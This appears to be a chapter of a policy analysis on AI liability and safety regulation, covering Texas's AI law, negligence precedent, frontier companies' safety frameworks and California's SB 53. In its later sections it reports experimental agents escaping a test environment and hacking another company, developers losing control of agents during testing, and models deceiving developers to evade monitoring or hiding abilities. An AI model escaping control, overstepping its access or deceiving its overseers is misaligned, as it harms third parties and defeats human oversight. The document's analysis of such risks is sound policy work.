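Most of the law's prohibitions for private companies depend on intent. For example, nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) protects a defendant from liability if the defendant "discovers a violation of this chapter through" feedback from other people, testing, following guidelines from state agencies, or "an internal review process". Internal review counts only if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version of" NIST's generative AI profile "or another nationally or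 internationally recognized risk management framework for artificial intelligence systems".

Lawyers may disagree about what this clause means. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, a law firm's summary, presents compliance with the NIST profile as a defence in its own right. The statute's grammar suggests a narrower reading, in which following a framework helps only a company that also found the violation through internal review. On this reading, the clause matters less than its fame suggests, because a company that found the violation through testing can use the defence without following a framework. The law's presumption of reasonable care also covers everybody, whether or not they follow a framework.

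Texas has no equivalent of Colorado's test of stringency. An alternative to the NIST framework only has to be "recognized", and the chapter doesn't say by whom. On its face, the clause lets a company choose the least demanding recognised framework, and there may be many to choose from. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that inconsistent standards for auditing AI are multiplying, with little clarity about which is appropriate for a given system. A court could insist on a framework that governments or established standards bodies use, but such a framework may still be weak.

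"Substantially complies" is also undefined. A court might count how many of the profile's suggested actions the company had taken. It might look only at the actions relevant to the violation, so that a company accused over a chatbot that encouraged suicide would have to show that it had tested for that behaviour. Or it might accept a documented process that covers the main topics. The last reading would protect the second canning company as well as the first. The first two are more demanding, but they are hard to reconcile with NIST's invitation to organisations to pick the actions that suit them. The profile is also a poor guide for systems that don't generate content, such as a program that ranks job applicants, although the law covers those too.

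Courts could eventually settle how much compliance is enough, but probably not soon. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, and only after giving the company 60 days to cure the violation. A company avoids the lawsuit if it cures the violation in that time and documents the cure and its policy changes. In *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*, Ferraro and Saber (2025) expected the law to subject many companies to review but few to punishment. Penalties for a violation that a company cannot cure run from $80,000 to $200,000, a small sum for a large developer.

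### Whether negligence law already supplies a minimum

The Texas defence applies only to actions that the attorney general brings under the statute. Someone injured by an AI system may still be able to sue for negligence, and some scholars think negligence law already provides the minimum standard that NIST left out.

Their main precedent is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about two tugs whose coal barges sank in a storm on the way up the Atlantic coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which could have picked up the weather forecasts. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still held the owner liable. Kierans and colleagues explain that the court weighed the cost of a receiver against the value of the cargo lost without one. An industry therefore cannot lower the standard of care just by collectively neglecting a cheap precaution.

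Kierans and colleagues apply this to AI in three steps. American courts ask what was reasonable and treat industry custom as evidence, but not as conclusive. NIST's guidance is good evidence of what is reasonable, because NIST has a reputation for even-handedness and consulted widely. A developer that ignores the guidance may therefore breach its duty of care, even if its competitors ignore it too. Their example is a suggested action in the generative AI profile, which is to devise a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk. Citing a 2024 review, they report that many frontier developers did not appear to have such a plan, and conclude that many companies already seem to be in breach of at least one duty.

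In principle, negligence law can do better than a regulator's minimum. Take the firm from the worked example earlier, which could spend $1 million, $5 million or $20 million on care, with expected losses to society of $60 million, $30 million and $10 million. A court that weighed costs as in *The T.J. Hooper* would require the highest level, since the last $15 million of care prevents $20 million of harm. A firm at that level owes nothing, and a firm below it owes damages for the harm it causes. The result depends on how much of that harm victims actually recover:

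| Share of the harm that victims recover | Low care: firm's total | Middle care: firm's total | High care: firm's total | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 8 | 20 | Low |
| 30% | 19 | 14 | 20 | Middle |
| 60% | 37 | 23 | 20 | High |

The firm chooses the highest level of care once victims recover more than half of the harm. The threshold was 75 percent in the earlier version, where the firm paid its share of the loss however careful it had been. It is lower here because the firm escapes liability altogether by being careful enough. If victims recover only 10 percent, however, the firm still takes the least care, even though the court's standard is strict.

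The share may well be low for AI, because harm is hard to trace to a developer's carelessness. Kierans and colleagues point to medicine, where it is hard to tell a doctor's mistake from a software malfunction even when a doctor reviews the software's advice. Developers also hold most of the evidence. The EU proposed giving claimants access to documents about high-risk AI systems but abandoned the proposal in 2025. An American claimant may be able to subpoena documents, but only after filing a lawsuit.

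Courts also act after the harm, but a firm that expects to pay damages has a reason to take care beforehand. Research on nuclear security that Kierans and colleagues cite found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly look beyond minimum compliance when they judge an operator's governance. But a developer worth $10 billion has no more to lose from causing $500 billion in damage than from causing $10 billion.

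A court would also need some basis for setting the level. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the missing precaution was a single device with a known price. A judge deciding whether 300 test answers were too few would have to ask how much more testing would have cost and how many poisonings it would have prevented. Expert witnesses could help, and the second canning company might well lose. But NIST's framework would be little help to the judge, since both companies followed GOVERN 1.3. The second company might even cite the framework in its defence.

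The guidance is more useful to a claimant when a company has skipped a step completely. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), a law firm's note, warns that NIST's draft cybersecurity profile could become a benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. A developer with no plan for halting a dangerous system is in a similar position to the owner of a tug with no radio. But a single page saying the developer will stop if the risk becomes unacceptable would arguably count as a plan. The claimant would then have to argue that the plan was inadequate, without a stated level to compare it with.

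Kierans and colleagues observe that neither the framework nor the generative AI profile gives a clear template for governance and reporting at frontier developers, and they ask NIST to add detailed templates and requirements to document decisions about risk. They also suggest that a federal body certify developers' practices and that certified developers receive a cap on liability, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the nuclear industry's liability for radiological accidents. Someone outside the company would then examine its practices before it received legal protection, whereas in Texas the question of compliance arises only after a violation.

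## AI companies' own safety frameworks

NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance. Frontier developers also set their own, but they have published promises about particular dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Outsiders can compare those promises with each other and, to some extent, with what the companies do.

### The White House commitments of 2023

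In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it), reward outsiders who find flaws, label AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models can do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

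Most of these commitments don't specify how much a company must do. For example, the companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, but not to give them any particular budget or authority. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed behind its competitors could have complied without doing anything. The September version instead set the threshold at each company's own best model.

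*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. Companies scored lowest by far on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies at zero.

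A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences against theft. Some of the 16 companies do little model development, so they have few weights to protect. The study also had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much of the 53 percent the companies would have done anyway. It establishes more firmly that nobody designed a way to monitor whether companies kept the commitments. Almost a year and a half after the first companies signed, an outsider often could not tell whether a company had broken a commitment or kept it without documenting it.

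### How a safety framework works

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each company would define the thresholds at which the risk from its models became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. In effect, each company agreed to write its own minimum standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve signatories that had published a framework and six that had not, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China.

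A typical framework starts with a capability threshold, which describes a dangerous ability. It then sets out the safeguards the company must have in place once a model reaches that threshold, and what the company will do if those safeguards aren't ready, such as stopping training or holding back the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this approach to three areas of capability, one of which is biology and chemistry.

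Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The safeguards include classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers), limits on who can get exemptions from this screening, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic introduced these safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold.

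To work as a minimum standard, a framework needs commitments specific enough to check. Suppose a company tests whether novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure. Without the model, 5 percent succeed, and the company sets its threshold at 20 percent with the model. If the result is above that threshold, the company will release the model only if its classifiers stop at least 99 of every 100 attempts by expert testers to get forbidden help. Anyone who saw the test results could tell whether the company had kept its promise. But if the threshold is "meaningful uplift", the safeguards are whatever is "appropriate" and the company "may consider" a pause, it would be very hard for the company to violate its framework.

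Even the version with numbers doesn't explain why 99 in 100 is enough. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The company would need to state its risk tolerance before anyone could judge whether that is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues give the example of tolerating a less than 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

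### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher initially scored the governance criteria from 0 to 100 percent, and another scored the rest. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 percent and a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would score 54 percent.

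| Part of risk management | Median | Copying the best of every peer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. Several describe the harm they want to prevent. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI uses a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But no company states what probability of such harm it would accept, and none sets a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which testers get past them.

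Promises of independent checks are also rare. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, a check on a company's risk management by employees who aren't involved in it. The Emirati company G42 promised yearly external audits. Anthropic promised a roughly yearly review by a third party, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had produced the required reports but would not assess whether its safeguards were adequate.

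Most of the frameworks also leave the most important decisions to the company's discretion. xAI, for example, writes that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Only four companies scored as high as 50 percent on having a clear policy to halt development when safeguards fall short.

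These scores cover what companies have written, and a company may do more or less than that. For instance, xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results. The scores also reward the presence of a promise regardless of its quality, so a company could score well for defining a threshold that is too high to catch anything. G42's third place deserves some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework.

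Other raters rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which also looks at conduct beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The scores are therefore better evidence that the frameworks rarely state a level an outsider could check than a guide to which company is safest.

### How the promises changed

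A company that writes its own standard can also rewrite it. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions from the two companies that revised their frameworks during the study, and found weaker wording in both:

- xAI's draft of February 2025 committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. By August, xAI "may" notify law enforcement, and the commitment to outside testing had gone.
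- Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. In the next version it kept "substantially" and dropped the figure. It also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function".

xAI's February draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack capabilities, and in August it published a final version without those thresholds. The timing doesn't show that xAI removed them because of Grok 4. But neither xAI nor Google DeepMind clearly explained its changes publicly, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether either company had learned something or wanted an easier standard. The comparison lists changes that lowered scores, so it doesn't establish that either framework became weaker overall.

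OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. The company had promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). Safety experts disagreed about the revision, and some praised its clearer risk categories.

Anthropic has kept a public record of changes to its safety policy and usually gives reasons for them. In its notes on past versions, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short of the policy during the first year. In one case, it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter deadline led to rushed tests. In another, some tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required, and the next version replaced that margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and its explanations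 are plausible. Still, Anthropic could change a standard it had missed, whereas an outside regulator might have told the company to meet it.

Anthropic made another such change on 14 May 2025, when it narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it announced that it was applying the narrower standard to Claude Opus 4. It reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting past the model's safeguards, and much less from a few employees who might be able to steal the weights.

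### Clauses about competitors

Some frameworks allow a company to lower its safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a framework in October 2025 took competitors' models into account in some way. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, though Amazon's wording only implies this. Under Meta's framework, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that model. If two companies' models could each help to cause the same catastrophe, arguably neither would reach the threshold.

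The reasoning behind these clauses is that a terrorist who can already get help from a careless company's model gains little when a second company relaxes its safeguards. If the second company keeps its safeguards strict, it therefore spends money and may lose customers while hardly making the world safer.

Williams and colleagues object that the company would first have to know what its competitor's model can do and how well the competitor's safeguards work. Companies already struggle to answer those questions about their own models. The terrorist would also have to know about the careless company's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The argument also doesn't apply as well to other risks. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of users, so a second careless chatbot adds to it. If each of two models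 has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent.

Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose six companies relax their safeguards one after another, each raising the total risk by 5 percent and considering that too small to matter. The total risk is then 34 percent higher (1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34).

OpenAI's clause has more conditions than most. The company must rigorously confirm what its competitor has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions would prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but its safeguards could still fall most of the way to that company's level. The least careful developer would therefore influence the standard for everyone else, whereas an ordinary minimum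 standard forces that developer to improve.

### Anthropic's 2026 change

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. The company described it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Many people took this commitment to be binding, but from October 2024 a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards.

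On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons but moved stronger ones, such as protecting model weights from theft by states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- Tests had not shown clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies finished after more powerful models were already available.
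- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report had found that security against the most capable states was not currently possible.

Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. Its main argument for not keeping the promise is that if a careful developer pauses and the others do not, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

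This argument depends on how others would respond to a pause. Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a pause would have been a credible signal that might have pushed governments and other companies to act, whereas a report admitting high risk would attract less attention. But they also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they came to view the new policy more favourably. The old promise had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a halt. Williams and Freund preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would not keep. They still worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reporting.

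Anthropic's safety reporting consists of a public list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. The goals are not binding, and the chief executive and another senior official normally decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. Under the July 2026 version of the framework, Anthropic must get an outside review if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review. Reviewers may publish their criticisms as long as they don't disclose confidential information. That is an improvement on the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, none of which promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

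The July version also commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone else, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety. If all its close competitors can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until it at least matches them. Neither promise applies when a close competitor can't make such a case, which is when competitive pressure is likely to be greatest. Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances but isn't obliged to pause.

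In November 2026, Anthropic went beyond these duties. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows human intentions and values). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei called the decision proactive and not a response to an incident, and that the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened.

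The delay shows that a developer may do more than its policy requires, at least for a few weeks. The share price suggests that investors did not regard the delay as very costly, though rumours of a major technical breakthrough at the company were circulating at the same time. Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether it has made enough progress. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. The difference roughly indicates how much more caution one company will accept when its competitors must do the same.

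### Frameworks as experiments

Stelling and colleagues distinguish two uses of a framework. It can help a company learn how to manage new risks, or it can let outsiders hold the company to account. Vague wording and frequent revisions are a problem for accountability but may be sensible for learning, because nobody knew in 2023 which tests and safeguards would work.

There is some evidence that AI companies learn from one another's safety practices. Anthropic reports that it developed more accurate classifiers to meet its own standard for biological and chemical weapons, and that some other companies then introduced similar ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and by early 2026 eleven other companies had one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) attributes this partly to recruitment, saying that when new employees tell the companies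 they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in it. This account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in believing it, but the spread of the frameworks is documented. California and the EU now have laws that call for such frameworks, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document explaining how its practices meet those laws' requirements.

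Nonbinding goals can still lead companies to do safety work. By January 2027, Anthropic aimed to have an internal method for finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons classifiers that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find flaws. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounty results. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but it had described in advance what would count as success.

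The low scores also partly reflect the choice of criteria. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, since it draws on practices that aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop. This is a good defence for the weak results on analysing risks, where even a company that copied every peer's best practice would score only 39 percent, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well. It hardly excuses the results on governance, where the same company would score 75 percent and the median is 20. Banks have long had internal auditors and risk committees, and AI companies could appoint them without a scientific breakthrough. Some of the best promises, however, came from companies with less advanced models, which may face less pressure to carry them out.

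Capability thresholds have been harder to define than their inventors expected. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research several times and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". For future models, it now prefers that developers make a strong argument for safety instead of following a fixed list of safeguards. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about which arguments are adequate, and concludes that third parties should probably decide. The NTSB reached a similar conclusion about automated driving when it asked NHTSA to evaluate developers' safety plans without waiting for agreed metrics.

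## California's law: a duty to publish a framework

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which was previously voluntary. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The state can fine a company that violates its own framework, but the law does not set a minimum level of safety that a framework must achieve.

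SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further. It would have required outside audits, a way to shut models down and clearer liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would also have created a state board to oversee the most powerful models, and it dealt with models posing an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophic harm. That phrase contains no number, and an official or a court would have had to decide what it meant, as with the American workplace safety duty. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. CalMatters describes SB 53 as the compromise that followed, favoring transparency over regulatory control.

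### Coverage and duties

*SB 53* (GovBuddy, 2025) applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall only on large developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) passed $500 million in the previous year. A company that has only trained models below the computing threshold has no duties under the law, however capable those models are. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

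The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A chatbot whose bad medical advice killed 200 people one at a time would fall outside the definition.

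A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
- applying safeguards in response to the test results
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
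- updating the framework
- securing unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to serious incidents
- internal governance
- managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models

The law sets no minimum level for any of the ten items. A company must describe its approach to using third parties, for example, but it could presumably comply by saying that it hardly uses them. The company must review its framework at least once a year and may weaken it at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve either document.

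A large developer releasing a new frontier model must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risk from models it uses internally. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about whether the developer is following its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

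The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document, report an incident or comply with the company's own framework. The 2023 White House commitments carried no such penalty.

### Incidents and whistleblowers

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Apart from deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have actually happened, the law covers only cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts even if nobody is hurt, but it must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer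 whose model escapes from a test environment and breaks into another company's computers could therefore argue that it has nothing to report. CalMatters also says the law sets a high bar, but its description leaves out the deception cases.

The whistleblower rules protect employees who tell the authorities, or certain colleagues, that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

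These protections extend only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations. But SB 53 requires no particular level of safety, so a company could create a serious danger without violating it. An engineer outside the safety team who reported such a danger might have less protection than a colleague on the team.

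### Why a vague promise is safer for the company

Under SB 53, a company that requires its classifiers to stop 99 of every 100 attempts to misuse a model has the same duty as one that requires only 60. Each must publish its rule and follow it. The legislature wrote in its findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". This is the closest the text comes to a general duty of care, but findings explain a law's purpose and don't bind anyone.

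This gives a company a reason to be careful about its wording. Suppose it can promise either that its classifiers will stop 99 in 100 or that they will be "appropriate". Just before a release, testers find that the classifiers stop 97. Under the first promise, the company has to improve them, weaken the framework or break the law. Under the second, it can call 97 appropriate, and the attorney general would have to persuade a court otherwise.

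To illustrate the incentive with invented figures, suppose the company expects to miss its target one year in five and release the model anyway. If the attorney general could prove a breach of the precise promise half the time and win the maximum fine of $1 million, the expected penalty would be $100,000 a year (0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million). If he could prove a breach of the vague promise only one time in fifty, it would be $4,000. The vague wording would save the company $96,000 a year with the same classifiers.

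The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is very little for a company of this size. Even the smallest company that the law counts as large takes in about $1.4 million a day. Legal costs and bad publicity probably matter more to a company, and they also give it a reason to make vague promises. The fine also gives a company little reason to keep a precise promise. If a delay would cost it $10 million, releasing the model and paying $1 million would be cheaper, unless a court counted the breach as many violations. The statute doesn't specify how to count them.

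Some forces push in the other direction. Customers and employees have more reason to believe a promise if breaking it is illegal, so a careful company might gain by making a promise that a careless rival would find too risky to copy. The attorney general could also argue that a framework full of words like "appropriate" fails to describe how the company sets its thresholds, and so isn't the document the law requires. If a court agreed, companies would have to be more specific, but they could still choose a lenient threshold as long as they stated it clearly.

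### The first year

The first public accusation that a company had violated the law came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, a level at which the company's framework called for special safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

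OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model did not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

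The dispute illustrates how loose wording can help a company, because the two sides were arguing about what OpenAI had promised before they could argue about whether it had kept the promise. It is poor evidence that SB 53 makes companies write loosely, because OpenAI had last revised its framework in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the law. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the alleged breach especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He summarized the law as requiring only that a company adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it, and change it when necessary instead of violating it.

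Other changes to the frameworks don't show a clear trend. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. The timing fits the incentive, but Anthropic gave other reasons and added some new promises in July. xAI had removed its specific thresholds in August 2025, before there was any such law. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that OpenAI rewrote its framework after its agents hacked another company in July 2026, but a company might do that after such an incident under any law. A better test would score successive versions of each framework on the same criteria, as Stelling and colleagues did, and compare companies the law covers with companies it doesn't.

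A company might also put its ambitious promises in one document and the minimum the law requires in another. OpenAI already publishes a separate explanation of how it meets the new laws. The statute defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a court might treat the promises in both documents as binding. Or it might count only the document the company calls its framework.

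The state's first major lawsuit against a frontier developer over the safety of its testing relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack, in which experimental agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. The caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

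The older laws have some advantages for the state. Bonta is seeking only $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), so he would need 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53. But he also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. And a court can find that dangerous testing is a public nuisance even if the company never promised to test safely. A judge could therefore end up deciding whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate, which SB 53 leaves to the company.

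The suit also suggests that the law has not given the state all the information it wants. Bonta opened a formal investigation and issued a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He says OpenAI has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give details of every incident. Many of these episodes may fall below the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, has asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

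### "Trust but verify"

The main defence of the law's design is that nobody knew enough in 2025 to set the missing level. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after his veto, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains how SB 53 applies it. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check what the companies say.

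Singer and colleagues present this as a response to the evidence dilemma, the choice between regulating too early and too late. A disclosure law commits the state to very little and produces evidence for later rules. If a dozen companies must publish their thresholds and test results, for example, a regulator can see which tests predicted trouble before making any of them compulsory. Singer and colleagues don't regard SB 53 as sufficient. They want California to build up its capacity for evaluation, make sure it learns of serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. (One contributor has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so some of them now work for organisations with a stake in the law.)

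The argument is stronger for SB 53 than it was for NHTSA's voluntary self-assessments, which only about a third of developers with California testing permits had filed. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework and makes it illegal to lie about it. The NTSB recommended that reports on automated driving be mandatory and that an official evaluate them. SB 53 includes the equivalent of the first recommendation but not the second.

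The "verify" half is therefore the weaker one. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, and the attorney general can sue, but SB 53 gives no official the power to inspect a company, test a model or reject a framework as inadequate. Companies can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, and the summaries on internal use are confidential. An official reading a risk summary would often have to take the company's word for the tests behind it. The evidence dilemma is a weak reason for this gap, because the state could let an outsider check those tests without choosing an acceptable level of risk.

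### Verifiers that nobody has to hire

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that prepare for outside checks, SB 813 and Assembly Bill (AB) 1405. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the first gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The agency must consider an applicant's technical skill and independence, and must set out how it could suspend or remove an auditor. An auditor may accept a fee from the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

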